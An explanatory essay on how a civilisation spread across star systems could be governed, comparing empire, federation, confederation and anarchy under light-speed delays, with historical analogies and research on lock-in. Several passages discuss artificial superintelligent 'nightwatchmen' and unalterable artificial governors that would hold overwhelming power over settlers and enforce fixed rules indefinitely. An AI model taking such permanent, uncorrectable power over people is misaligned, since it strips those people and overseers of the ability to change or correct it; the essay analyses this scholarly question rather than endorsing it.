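# Federation or Empire Among the Stars: How a Civilisation Spread Across Star Systems Could Be Governed, and How Its Form Could Become Permanent

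## The question and the forms of government compared

Interstellar governance concerns how a civilisation living around many stars could make and enforce laws and settle disputes among its parts. Nobody knows of such a civilisation, and humans have not yet visited another planet, so the subject rests on physics, political theory and historical analogy. Its firmest premise, from physics, is that nothing travels faster than light.

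If two towns at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, both claimed the same ice mine and asked a court on Earth to decide, their request would take about 4.2 years to arrive, because Proxima is about 4.2 light-years away. Even if the court answered the same day, its judgment would reach the towns about eight and a half years after they asked for it, and a ship carrying officers to enforce it would take longer. This delay, one year each way for every light-year of distance, is called light lag. A settlement 500 light-years away would wait a thousand years for an answer, and the Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across. Haqq-Misra (2023) concludes in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* that communication delays may make some local decision-making inevitable. Even so, one centre might still rule through agents it sends out in advance, the settlements might form a union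 that divides authority, or they might have no common authority at all.

Three groups of writers have approached this choice, and the first, scholars of liberty in space, starts from the individual settler. In *An essay on extraterrestrial liberty* (2008), the astrobiologist Charles Cockell warned that the usual protections against tyranny are weak or absent beyond Earth, and that the legal institutions needed to protect freedom there could themselves become despotic. Crawford (2015), in *Interplanetary federalism*, responded with a federal plan meant to protect diversity among colonies, reduce the risk of war and secure individual rights. That plan covers the Solar System, where light reaches even Neptune in about four hours, so applying it to other star systems requires further argument. Crawford later defended federal principles in *Brightening the Skies*, a reply to *Dark Skies* (2020),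 in which the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that parts of the programme of space expansion are too dangerous to pursue.

Researchers who study extraterrestrial civilisations want to explain why astronomers see no sign of any. Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads from star to star, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources more efficiently. Ćirković's *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) reviews two related proposals: Haqq-Misra and Baum think large-scale expansion is too demanding to sustain, while in Parkinson's containment scenario, efficient city-states hem in would-be empire-builders. In these works "empire" means expansion, not rule over subjects, so a free league of a thousand star systems would count as an empire-state. Ćirković does make one political argument, that an expanding power keeps large forces which its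 rulers could turn on their own citizens, but he calls the resulting advantage for the city-state weak.

Writers on the long-term future care most about permanence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and several authors at Forethought, a research organisation, ask whether an early arrangement could determine the course of civilisation for millions of years or more. Most of the newer terms below come from them.

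### Sovereignty and three questions about rules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Sovereignty* gives the term's core meaning as supreme authority within a territory. Authority is more than force; the philosopher R. P. Wolff describes it as "the right to command and correlatively the right to be obeyed". Supremacy means that there is no one above the holder to whom its decisions can be appealed. A holder can be supreme on some matters and not on others, as members of the European Union are on defence but not on trade policy. The idea of a federation makes sense only if supremacy can be limited in this way.

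Haqq-Misra explains that under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no state may claim territory in space, but each state keeps jurisdiction over the objects and people it launches. The first ship to Proxima would therefore be under its home country's law, even though that country could not own any territory there.

The possible arrangements can be classified by who writes the rules, who enforces them locally, and whether a member may leave or at least help change the rules.

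According to Columbia Law School (2025), the political scientist Michael Doyle defines an empire as a relationship of effective political control that some societies (metropoles) impose on others (peripheries). In an interstellar empire, one centre would rule dependent systems that had not agreed to its rule, could not leave and had no share in its decisions. The definition does not depend on distance or size.

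A federation has a common government and member governments, and each holds final authority over different matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) entry adds that neither level can alter the division of powers alone, and that the common government acts directly on individual citizens as well as on the members. David Hume's plan for a "perfect commonwealth" gave local legislatures real powers, but central bodies could always overrule them, so it was not federal by this standard. A colony that governs itself only until Earth objects is not part of a federation either.

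A confederation is looser than a federation, as its members keep full sovereignty and lend limited powers to common bodies. Typically, members can leave and can veto decisions on many issues, and central decisions bind their governments but not their citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the North American states of 1776–1787 and Switzerland from 1291 to 1847 as examples. Haqq-Misra doubts that today's states would accept an interstellar federation with jurisdiction over them, citing the countries that stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention partly because it set up a new seabed authority. He offers this as a working hypothesis based on precedent, and it applies more to the states that launch the ships than to societies that might develop light-years away.

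Galactic anarchy means many self-governing star systems with no common authority above them. The phrase comes from Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which applies it to a future in which everyone sets up whatever society they like. "Anarchy" is used here as in international relations, where it means the lack of a higher authority over states. France and Japan are in anarchy with respect to each other, even though each has police within its own borders.

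| Form | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them locally | May a member leave, or share in changing them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empire | The centre | The centre's agents, or local rulers who depend on it | Neither |
| Federation | The common government on some matters, each member on the rest | Both governments, each in its own field | Shares in changes; usually may not leave on its own decision |
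| Confederation | The members, who delegate some tasks | The members | Both, often with a veto |
| Galactic anarchy | Each star system for itself | Each star system | No common rules to leave or change |

A charter is a founding document that fixes a settlement's powers, duties and rights before the settlement exists. It is not in the table because it is a way of starting a government rather than a kind of government, and it could set up either a dependency or a full member of a federation. Charters matter more among the stars than they have on Earth. Political theorists describe two usual routes to a federal order. Either independent states pool some of their powers, or a unitary state hands some powers down to hold itself together. A new settlement at an empty star fits neither description well, because before the ship arrives no society exists there to pool powers or demand them.

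### The singleton

The other missing term is the singleton, which Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. All singletons can solve coordination problems that a crowd of independent powers cannot, such as arms races or a wasteful rush to claim the stars. The main danger, also common to all singletons, is that if one goes bad, the whole civilisation does too. When one state among many goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform.

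A singleton can be a democracy as well as an empire. Bostrom lists a democratic world republic as one possible kind, says that a singleton may contain an enormous variety of agents with goals of their own, and allows that its inhabitants or their elected representatives may decide what it does. A federation qualifies if its common institutions can defeat every challenge to the constitution. It divides authority between two levels of government, but the procedure for amending the constitution stands above both, and the members acting together through that procedure are the single agency at the top. This reading is broad, but it fits Bostrom's deliberately broad usage. A confederation whose members can leave at will does not qualify, because its supremacy lasts only as long as they consent.

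An empire need not be a singleton either. In the nineteenth-century scramble for Africa, the central case in Doyle's book *Empires*, several European powers competed for possessions and none could stop the rest. On Bostrom's account, a government of the whole Earth would stop being a singleton once independent colonies existed within reach of it. Settling other stars can therefore end a singleton if it fails to extend its control to the new settlements.

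### Three hard cases

Suppose a colony 500 light-years away acknowledges Earth as its sovereign. Every order from Earth responds to a report that is already 500 years old, and takes another 500 years to arrive. This is probably not an empire under Doyle's definition, which requires control to be "effective". Earth has the title, and perhaps the settlers' respect, which gives it some authority, but the colony's own government makes and enforces all the rules. In practice this is galactic anarchy with a ceremonial head. It would probably count as an empire if the founders had sent enforcers with the settlers, human or artificial, with standing instructions and the means to impose them. The settlers would then live under rules from Earth that they could not alter or escape, and the delay in receiving new orders would make little difference to them.

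A thousand settlements could also obey one code without having a capital. Forethought's nightwatchman essay proposes a version of this. Every colonising probe would carry a nightwatchman, an artificial superintelligence far more capable than any person, which would keep overwhelming power in its new star system, enforce a short universal code and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves. This is not galactic anarchy, because the inhabitants have a superior on matters the code covers and cannot appeal its decisions. The arrangement is closer to federation if the inhabitants can amend the code, and closer to empire if they cannot. The essay suggests that if everyone votes for a new prohibition, the nightwatchmen in every system should adopt it, which would give the inhabitants a share in making the rules. Without that vote, they would be subjects of the code's framers, who may have died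 long before.

The same thousand settlements might instead share a code merely because each of them likes it. If a settlement could repeal the code without consequence, they are independent systems with similar laws. Bostrom allows that a civilisation whose members all come to accept fundamentally the same values could count as a singleton by convergence alone. That seems too generous by his own definition, which requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. Agreement without enforcement can do that only while nobody changes their mind. His related case is stronger. In it, a moral code requires its followers to favour other followers, and there is enough monitoring that outsiders find it in their interest to join. The code is then enforced even though no central office directs it.

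Theorists have long disagreed about whether a federation should let its members secede. Montesquieu's "confederate republic" reserved a right to secede. Rousseau, setting out the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a peaceful Europe, listed among its conditions that secession must be illegal and that the joint forces must be stronger than any single state, though any change to the agreement needed unanimity. A ban on leaving does not by itself turn a union into an empire, because the members still share in making and changing the rules, but it makes that share much more important. If a distant member may not leave and its vote regularly arrives after the others have decided, its position comes to resemble that of an empire's periphery, even if the constitution calls it an equal member.

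### Two definitions of lock-in

Any of these forms might last a few centuries and then give way to another, as governments on Earth have done. Some writers fear, and others hope, that one of them will become permanent. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and introduces lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

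Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), quote that last phrase but reject it as a definition. They say instead that a feature of the long-term future locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those that an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours would assign. Their examples include human extinction and a case in which many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and coordination among them becomes permanently infeasible.

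They object that Ord's phrase "impossible to change" doesn't specify for whom change is impossible. Suppose that a ruler with total control over ten thousand systems could abolish the empire at any time by giving an order, but never will. Because change is possible, the empire is not locked in on a strict reading of Ord's phrase, but it is on the uncertainty definition. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), regards such rulers as among the central cases the concept should capture. Dispersal raises a similar problem. After the colonists scatter, each system can rewrite its own constitution whenever it likes, but no one can create a common government. Whether change is "almost impossible" then depends on whether one asks about a single system or about the whole. The uncertainty definition handles this more easily, because one first names the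 feature (here, whether a union ever forms) and then asks how many outcomes remain likely.

The newer definition has drawbacks, as those who proposed it acknowledge. It does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of people who have thought for a long time and remain open to persuasion. MacAskill adds that there is no clear threshold for "notable" uncertainty. The definition is also neutral about value, so a lasting guarantee of basic rights would count as lock-in too. How anyone could make an arrangement last so long is a separate question, and the answer depends largely on artificial intelligence.

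### Offence and defence dominance

Permanence also depends on how difficult conquest is. In international relations, defence dominance means that holding territory is significantly easier and requires fewer resources than taking it. Offence dominance means that the attacker has the advantage. Both terms describe technology and geography, not how peaceful the parties are. As an invented example, suppose that for every unit of resources a system uses on defence, an invader must use a hundred to conquer it. A neighbour fifty times richer could not take the system. If the invader needed only half a unit, even a poorer neighbour could.

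On Earth such advantages have been temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until new weapons overcame them. MacAskill thinks that star systems might be strongly defence dominant even once technology has stopped advancing, in which case whoever held them at the start could keep them indefinitely. This is a conjecture about weapons that nobody has built. Offence dominance would help an empire expand, but it would also expose the empire's capital to any colony that struck first. Strong defence dominance would protect small independent systems from conquest, and rebels equally well. A federation could then hold a seceding member only if it already had enforcers inside that member's star system.

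## How far a central government can rule when messages take years

The simplest argument against an interstellar empire has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A government rules a territory only if reports from it, orders to it and force against the disobedient arrive in time to matter.
2. Between stars, all of these arrive years to millennia late.
3. So no centre can rule settlements around other stars.

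The second premise follows from arithmetic. If a settlement d light-years from the capital rebels, the news takes d years to arrive, and an order sent back the same day arrives 2d years after the revolt. A fleet sent instead, at a fraction v of light speed, arrives d + d/v years after the revolt, and the capital waits another d years to learn whether it won. Nobody has built a ship that could carry soldiers to another star, so the fleet speeds used below, half and a tenth of light speed, are assumptions.

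| Distance | Order arrives after | Fleet at half light speed arrives after | Fleet at a tenth of light speed arrives after | Capital hears how the slower fleet fared after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 light-years | 8 years | 12 years | 44 years | 48 years |
| 50 light-years | 100 years | 150 years | 550 years | 600 years |
| 50,000 light-years | 100,000 years | 150,000 years | 550,000 years | 600,000 years |

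Fifty thousand light-years is about half the width of the Milky Way. The slower fleet's voyage across that distance would last longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed.

The first premise is harder to assess, because "in time to matter" depends on what the capital is trying to do. Setting a settlement's budget every year requires much faster messages than maintaining a ban on private armies. The only direct evidence comes from empires on Earth, which also had to govern through slow messages for most of history.

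### Slow mail and empires on Earth

Forethought's nightwatchman essay cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. Light travels a quarter of a light-year in three months, well beyond every planet of the Solar System, but the nearest star is about 17 times that distance away. A message to a settlement 50 light-years away would take 200 times as long as Kohler's three months, and a message to one 50,000 light-years away would take 200,000 times as long.

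Three months is probably not the longest delay at which a central government can rule. According to the University of Sydney's *That Old Tyrant Distance* (2016), the trip from Sydney to London took six months at best in the formative period of the Australian colonies, which is double Kohler's figure for the same route. Spain held the Philippines for three centuries, although letters from Manila usually crossed the Pacific, Mexico and the Atlantic to reach the king. But no port on Earth was more than a year or two from any capital, so history has no example, successful or failed, of an empire with a ten-year delay. Forethought itself calls it unclear how quickly cohesion falls as the delay grows.

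That uncertainty supports the case for an interstellar empire less than it seems to. Even if the true limit were ten times Kohler's figure, it would be only two and a half light-years, and no other star is that close to the Sun. Anyone who argues from history that such an empire could work has to extrapolate well beyond the historical record.

Distance is also a poor predictor of what happens to particular colonies. Britain's American colonies were much closer to London than Australia was, yet they rebelled and Australia stayed in the empire. Even so, most of the Australian colonies were already running their own internal affairs by the time the telegraph arrived in 1872. An empire can therefore "cohere" in Kohler's sense while its centre controls very little, and the three-month figure may overstate how far actual rule extended.

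The British politician Edmund Burke gave the classic statement of the problem in March 1775, a month before fighting began in the American colonies. In *On Moving His Resolutions for Conciliation with the Colonies*, he argued that Parliament could change the causes of the colonists' character, prosecute them as criminals, or yield to them. He wanted it to yield, partly because of the distance. Burke told the House of Commons that with three thousand miles of ocean in between, "months pass between the order and the execution", and that failing to explain a single point quickly can defeat a whole system.

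Distance delays explanations as well as news, and even a well-timed order leaves some questions open. If a new tax law doesn't make clear whether molasses counts as sugar, a customs officer in London can ask that afternoon. An officer in Boston has to guess, act on the guess for months, and perhaps reverse it when the answer comes. At 50 light-years the answer would take a century, and by then the guess would be long-settled local law.

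### How Spain governed by letter

Spain is the best counterexample to the claim that slow mail makes rule impossible. Phelan (2018), in *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española*, the Spanish translation of a 1960 essay, argues that Spain kept its scattered dominions stable for three centuries without relying heavily on military coercion. He credits this mainly to the Church and the royal bureaucracy. His explanation of how the bureaucracy worked bears directly on the first premise.

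The king and his Council of the Indies governed America through viceroys. Díaz Barrera (2024), in *The New Spanish Viceroy as a Node in the Government Correspondence*, describes the viceroy as a relay who gathered papers from the provinces, passed them on to the court, and had authority to intervene to see that the king's will was done. The Crown itself appointed the high court judges and treasury officials, who wrote directly to the Council. Bishops could also write to it, so a viceroy who governed badly could not stop the news from leaving.

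Phelan borrows the rest of his explanation from Andrew Gunder Frank's study of Soviet industry. Superiors set several standards that partly conflict, and leave it unclear which matters most. In an invented example, the Council in Madrid orders a governor to raise more silver and also to lighten the miners' labour. He cannot fully do both, so he chooses according to local conditions, which he knows better than the Council does. But the Council can later punish him for neglecting either order, so he has to keep guessing what it wants. This system gave officials discretion without making them independent. Formal inspections and judicial reviews of their conduct kept the threat of punishment real.

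An official who thought a royal order would harm his territory could invoke the formula "I obey but I do not comply" (*obedezco pero no cumplo*), which acknowledged the king's authority while leaving the order unenforced. *The King's Living Image*, a review on Not Even Past of a book by the historian Alejandro Cañeque, cautions against reading this as plain disregard for the law. On Phelan's account, the formula helped keep the system working because it let local officials stop a mistaken order without rebelling.

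The first premise is too strong, because Spain ruled even though its orders often arrived too late to fit the facts. Its system did need officials to face the consequences of misconduct while they were still alive and in the king's service. This suggests a different limit from Kohler's, set by the length of a career. At 4 light-years, a capital could dismiss a corrupt governor eight years after the offence, which is slow but not absurd, provided that someone on the spot was willing to carry out the dismissal. At 50 light-years, the dismissal would arrive a century after the offence, and no ordinary human governor would have reason to fear it.

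### Freitas on dispersion

In *Xenology* (1979), Robert Freitas tried to work out how distance would shape governments anywhere in the universe. He calls the separation between political units "dispersion" and measures it in either distance or communication time. Dispersion limits a government by restricting both its messages and its ability to transport what he calls the means of control. He puts dispersion at a billionth of a light-year within a planet, about 10 light-years between stars in the galaxy's disk, and a million light-years between galaxies.

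Freitas then considers four technological cases, depending on whether ships, messages, both or neither can outrun light. Only the case where neither can is compatible with known physics, and there he judges empire "virtually impossible". He quotes a science fiction writer's argument that a punitive expedition would be "punishing the grandchildren of a generation that seceded from the Empire". Light lag also weakens the centre's control over its own fleet department. The same writer notes that officials in the capital could collect money for a rescue fleet, certify that the ships had left, and keep the money, and sixty years might pass before anyone found out.

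The wider predictions in *Xenology* are less convincing. Freitas expects high dispersion to produce weak alliances, piracy, free markets, barter and a libertarianism that is "all but mandatory", citing island chains, desert nomads and Arctic peoples as support. The islands fit only loosely. By his own account, a military and religious ruler presided over the Tongan islands, and an absolute monarch ruled Indonesia before colonisation. He credits modern communications with bringing Hawaii under one government, but Kamehameha I had united the islands by 1810, decades before any telegraph reached them. The inference about freedom is also flawed, because even if a capital 50 light-years away cannot oppress a settlement, the settlement's own government could still oppress the people living there.

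A more recent essay, The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, reaches a similar conclusion about capitals: "No single capital can govern across light-speed delay in any ordinary sense." Its reason is that empire depends on command and communication sharing the same clock. Spain's empire refutes that as a general law, although the phrase "in any ordinary sense" allows for unusual kinds of government.

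### Haqq-Misra's test

Haqq-Misra compares proposals for interstellar government using a three-part test, and does not treat light lag as decisive by itself. He asks whether a proposal is consistent with the Outer Space Treaty, fits the precedents set by earlier treaties, and respects what he calls hard constraints. A proposal need not pass every part, since states can leave treaties and precedents can be misleading. Based on the precedents, he expects resistance to any new authority above states. He also expects that not all major space powers will accept compulsory sharing of resources, and that too few will sign new space treaties.

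The hard constraints are technical capability, political feasibility and long-term sustainability. To be politically feasible, a proposal for a very different future must include a plausible path from the present to that future, but it doesn't need the approval of today's governments.

The constraint on technical capability may weaken an empire the most. A settlement on Mars could receive supplies from Earth about every 26 months, when the planets are closest, and Earth could threaten to withhold them. An interstellar settlement has to be self-sufficient, because no supplies could reach it in time to save it. The capital therefore loses the easiest way to coerce a nearby colony. Any remaining threat would have to be carried out by a fleet, with the travel times in the table above, and several generations in the capital would have to keep funding the policy before anyone there learned whether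 it had worked. Haqq-Misra notes that human institutions already struggle to manage projects on that timescale.

### Forgan's simulations

The astronomer Duncan Forgan has quantitatively studied a related question, whether one culture could set common norms for the whole galaxy. He was testing the zoo hypothesis, which holds that alien civilisations have agreed to leave Earth alone. Every civilisation would have to comply, and one proposal is that the first civilisation taught its norms to all later ones.

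Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, measures whether this is possible with a quantity H. For two civilisations that arise one after the other, separated by a time T and a distance D,

H = (cT)² − D²

where c is the speed of light. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilisation can arrive before the younger one is able to receive it, so the younger one grows up under the older one's influence. If H is negative, the younger one develops its own norms first. Take two civilisations 10,000 light-years apart. If the second arises 20,000 years after the first, the signal gets there with 10,000 years to spare. If it arises only 5,000 years after, the signal is 5,000 years late.

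Forgan first placed between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random in a ring around the galactic centre, with random starting times, and ran this model 10,000 times for each of five settings. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of influence broke repeatedly. He then did 30 runs of a more realistic model of the galaxy, in which stars, planets and life developed over time. The chain broke in every run, even when civilisations were rare, and H was negative most of the time when the galaxy was crowded. Forgan concluded that several partial hegemonies were more likely than a total one, unless a very long-lived early civilisation could repair the chain wherever it broke.

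The later paper, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?* (Forgan, 2016), narrows that exception. It sorts simulated civilisations into groups. The earliest civilisation leads the first group, and every civilisation its signals reach in time joins. The earliest one left over starts the next group. Even the most favourable setting produced about three groups when civilisations lasted 100,000 years on average. With 500 civilisations, a single group required an average lifetime above roughly 250,000 years. Forgan's overall conclusion is stricter, that a single group requires all civilisations to last much longer than a million years and to arise close together in time. One ancient civilisation surrounded by short-lived ones failed to unite the galaxy, because lasting longer does not make its signals travel faster.

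These are toy models, as Forgan says, and they concern species that evolved separately. A civilisation's own colonies are different because a signal can always reach the destination before the ship does. A ship travelling at a fraction v of light speed takes D/v years to arrive. Using that travel time as T gives H = D²(1/v² − 1), which is positive for every possible ship. At a tenth of light speed, a ship needs 500 years to reach a star 50 light-years away, and a message sent on the day it leaves would arrive 450 years before it. The founders' rules can therefore always arrive before the colonists, so the failure that breaks up Forgan's galaxy does not happen when a colony is founded. It can still happen later, because norms drift even within a connected group, as Forgan observes, and a colony's parent learns of each change only after the delay.

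### Would an advanced civilisation spread at all?

In "Against the Empire", Ćirković uses the same physics to question whether there would be distant settlements to govern. He argues that expansion past some critical size makes a civilisation less efficient because of latency, limited bandwidth and noise. If its members are digital minds that care mostly about computation, moving half of them to another star would make every exchange between the halves take years. A compact city-state would avoid that delay, even if it brought in resources from a few neighbouring stars. It could still watch the rest of the galaxy through tiny probes.

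He adds that such minds would have lost the biological drive to multiply and fill new territory, and would have little economic need to do so. Stars convert less than one per cent of their mass into usable energy by fusion, while the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times more, so a careful civilisation could live on local resources for cosmological lengths of time. Astronomers have also found no galaxy that a civilisation has visibly taken over. He argues from history that city-states have far outnumbered empires, of which he counts no more than two dozen. He admits that this is his weakest argument. Counting states also gives a village-sized republic the same weight as an empire like Assyria.

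The main difficulty with Ćirković's model is that it has to hold for nearly everyone. He criticises other explanations of the silent sky because some civilisations might escape them, and the same objection applies to his own. A city-state of a trillion minds, nearly all content to stay at home, might still contain a few thousand who want a star to themselves. If they leave and found settlements that found others, the galaxy fills up anyway, and the settlers are the people who least wanted to live with the majority. The model gives a good reason why a centre might not want an empire, but much less reason to expect that there will be no settlements to govern.

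### Governors with standing instructions

An emperor could send a governor with each ship, along with instructions for whatever the settlement was likely to face, instead of answering every letter himself. Spain's viceroys show that this can work. *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*, an essay in The Space Review, goes further and predicts that law in space will rely on rules built into equipment and checked afterwards. An embargo, for example, might work through expiring access keys instead of patrol ships.

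In the extract published by Teaching American History as *Speech on Conciliation with America*, Burke told the Commons not to dream that letters of office and instructions held the empire together. He called them "dead instruments". He thought the colonists stayed loyal because they connected their own rights with British government, and that no document would replace that connection if it broke. His argument applies even more strongly to a starship. After a 500-year voyage, with 25 years to a generation, the people who land are twenty generations removed from those who took the oath. Their governor has grown up among them, has never met anyone from the capital and cannot expect the capital to send a replacement.

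The objection therefore succeeds only if something keeps the governor faithful after the capital can no longer reward or punish anyone. Shared conviction might do this for a while. An artificial governor that does not age, and that later generations cannot alter, might follow the capital's instructions for much longer. Burke's "dead instruments" were dead because they needed people to carry them out, but a machine able to enforce its own instructions would not need anyone to do so. Nobody knows whether such a machine could be built to stay reliable for that long, but light lag would not prevent it.

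### Minds for which a century is short

A century's delay in messages may matter only to beings who live less than a century. Three months is about 1/280 of a seventy-year life. A ruler would have to live 14,000 years for a 50-year delay to take up the same share of their life, and 14 million years for a 50,000-year delay. A digital mind could get a similar effect by running slowly. If it ran at 1/200 of normal speed, a message from 50 light-years away would seem to take three months to arrive.

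If a governor expects to live for 14,000 years, a penalty that arrives in 150 years falls on him and not on his descendants, so he has a reason to behave. Spain had this hold over its governors, but an interstellar empire of people with ordinary lifespans would not. Long life does not help the capital supervise events, however, because that depends on how much the settlement changes while a message is under way. If the colonists live at the ordinary human pace, a century is still long enough for them to write a new constitution and for its original purpose to be forgotten.

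The delay would feel shorter to everyone only if the colonists slowed down too, and each of them would have a motive not to. A faction that ran at normal speed while the rest of its system ran two hundred times slower could plan, build and arm for two centuries in what the others experienced as one year. Someone in the same system would have to stop it. Digital minds may also prefer to run faster than humans, and at a thousand times human speed, an eight-year exchange with the nearest stars would feel like eight thousand years.

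### Controlling departures

A capital could also give up on governing distant settlements and control only who leaves, in what ships and with what on board. This avoids light lag because the people it controls are still at home, within reach of its courts and police. Forethought suggests delaying the first probes until people have had time to decide the rules those probes will carry. It does not think every craft needs to be restricted, since very slow probes, or ones without self-replicating technology, could not win a race for territory. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows where the threshold for danger lies.

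A capital that wants to control expansion has to do so before the first ship capable of reaching another star leaves. Suppose an unauthorised ship sets out for a star 50 light-years away at 90 per cent of light speed, and the authorities send another after it ten years later at 99 per cent. The first ship arrives after about 56 years and the second after about 61. By then the settlers have had five years to build defences, which may be enough if star systems are easier to hold than to take.

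Controlling the first departures is not enough, though, because colonies can launch ships of their own and the capital can watch only its own port. The capital's control lasts past the first generation of settlements only if each ship carries something that will police departures from its destination.

All three objections therefore correct the first premise in the same way. The premise is true of supervision, since a capital 50 light-years from a settlement cannot learn what it is doing, respond and punish disobedience in time, and even at 4 light-years could do so only very slowly. But it is false of rules that the founders fix in advance and send with the means of enforcing them, because these need no later message from the capital. An empire run by such rules remains possible at 50,000 light-years, although its subjects would live under decisions made before their world was settled. It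 would also be very slow to correct its mistakes. If settlers 50 light-years away found a dangerous flaw in their rules that only the capital could fix, they would have to live with it for at least a hundred years.

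## The case for federation and founding charters

A federation would give settlers a say in their rules, unlike an empire run on rules its founders had fixed in advance. The fullest case for a federation in space comes from Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck, University of London. He has argued since the early 1990s that space exploration and world government belong together, and he now wants a federal government of Earth to grow into an interplanetary one.

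### Crawford's three criteria

Crawford also uses the three aims of the 2015 plan (diversity among the colonies, less risk of war, and individual rights) as criteria for judging any government of the Solar System. He claims that only a federal system can meet all three at once.

The case for federation rests on ruling out the alternatives. One central government for the whole Solar System might keep the peace, but it would put very different societies under the same laws. Full independence would protect their differences, but Crawford agrees with Kant that neighbouring independent states are essentially at war unless a federal union restrains them. Independence would also leave the victims of a tyrannical colony with no one outside it to appeal to. A league of sovereign members does little better. Crawford's example is the United Nations, which he sees as one more forum where governments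 pursue their own interests.

In his view, a federation avoids these failures by following subsidiarity, the principle that a higher level of government should handle only what lower levels cannot handle effectively. A colony on Mars would choose the language of its own schools, because the choice affects nobody else. If several colonies draw water from one ice sheet, a government of Mars would divide the water. A plan to steer an asteroid past Earth would go to the interplanetary government, because a colony's mistake could kill people who have no vote there.

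The list of powers comes from several works. Crawford (2021), in *Who Speaks for Humanity?*, names the problems that a government of Earth should handle, and Crawford (2017), in *Space, World Government, and a 'Vast Future' for Humanity*, adds duties in space. Combined with the 2022 chapter, they give roughly this division:

| Level | What it would decide |
|---|---|
| A single colony or nation | Everything that concerns only itself |
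| A planet with many colonies or nations | On Earth: war between nations, climate change and pollution, loss of habitats, pandemics, large eruptions, world development, the global commons |
| The Solar System | Peace among the colonies and with Earth, hazardous acts such as moving asteroids, legal title to space resources, a guarantee of individual rights |

The first and third criteria can conflict. A colony founded to practise a strict religion might want to punish people who abandon it, and respect for diversity would allow this. Crawford's plan would not, because the common government guarantees rights, and local officials would find that guarantee hard to overturn. Under subsidiarity, somebody also has to decide whether a colony is handling a matter "effectively", and existing federations usually leave such disputes to a high court.

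Crawford's main evidence is the United States. Montesquieu observed that new members can always join a federal union, and the American one grew from thirteen states to fifty. Its federal institutions would work much the same if Hawaii, which joined in 1959, were a colony on Mars. The Constitution guaranteed each new state a republican government from its creation, and Crawford points out that none has lapsed into totalitarianism, though he doesn't rule out a future American autocracy.

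But avoiding totalitarianism is a low standard. Several of those states allowed slavery until the 1860s, and many later kept Black citizens from voting for generations, all under the same guarantee. The guarantee helped most when the federal government acted on it. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used troops to keep nine Black students out of a school in Little Rock, and within three weeks President Eisenhower had sent soldiers to escort them in. Crawford also has to account for the Civil War. Following the scholar Ira Straus, he argues that union prevented many more wars than the one fought within it, and he compares North America with South America, where former colonies fought more wars with each other. The comparison gives his argument some support, but the two continents differed in much besides federalism.

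### Deudney's objection and Crawford's reply

Daniel Deudney also favours a government of Earth with limited powers, but in *Dark Skies* he opposes "habitat" expansion, by which he means colonies, mining and large structures in space. He supports using satellites to monitor treaties and defend the planet against asteroids.

His first reason is war. Colonies might fight over resources, or fight Earth, and anyone able to move an asteroid could aim it at a city. Crawford accepts that the danger is real. In *The lethality of interplanetary warfare*, Crawford and Baxter (2015) argue that an interplanetary war of independence, unlike the American one, would threaten the survival of the human species. They conclude that a political framework has to guarantee the colonies' liberty so that they never need to fight for it.

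The second reason is tyranny, which Deudney expects both in the colonies and on Earth. He follows Cockell in thinking that the space environment favours totalitarian rule in the colonies. On Earth, a world government without outside rivals would have no need to mobilise for war, but independent colonies would be rivals, and he thinks fear of them could turn a free government into a repressive one. Alexander Hamilton made the same point about nations in constant danger, which become "willing to run the risk of being less free". Deudney would therefore delay colonisation for at least several centuries.

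Crawford replies that colonies that belong to a federation from the start are not outside rivals. He adds that any world government will have to concentrate some power to deal with pandemics or climate change, so humanity must learn to restrain such a government whether or not it leaves Earth. He also rejects the space advocate Robert Zubrin's argument that settlers will preserve their freedom by avoiding tyrannical colonies. Most immigrants to America, he says, went to a country that already had a constitution rather than to an ungoverned wilderness.

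The first reply works only if Earth can check that members are keeping their promises. It probably could within the Solar System, since inspectors could reach Mars in a year or so. The reply also depends on timing. Deudney dismisses interplanetary federation as impractical, citing failed attempts to federate the British Empire. Crawford calls that analogy forced, and he expects world government and space colonies to develop together over roughly the next century, so that colonies can join before they become separate powers. The analogy fits interstellar settlements better, because Canada and Australia had their own governments before anyone tried to federate them with Britain, and a settlement that waits decades for each message will also have to develop its own government.

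A federation also needs people who feel that they belong together. The political theorist Hans Morgenthau objected to world government on the grounds that Americans were already one community before they had a constitution. Crawford hopes that photographs of Earth from space will give the whole planet a similar sense of community. That may work for people on Earth or Mars, but someone born 50 light-years away would see the Sun as a star barely visible without a telescope.

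### From light-hours to light-years

Crawford uses Deudney's idea of "effective distance", the time a message takes to travel between two places, to answer the claim that the Solar System is too large for a federation. By this measure, the whole Solar System is much smaller than the original United States. Light from Earth reaches Mars in about 20 minutes at most and Pluto in about 5 hours, while a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia in 1787 might have taken weeks.

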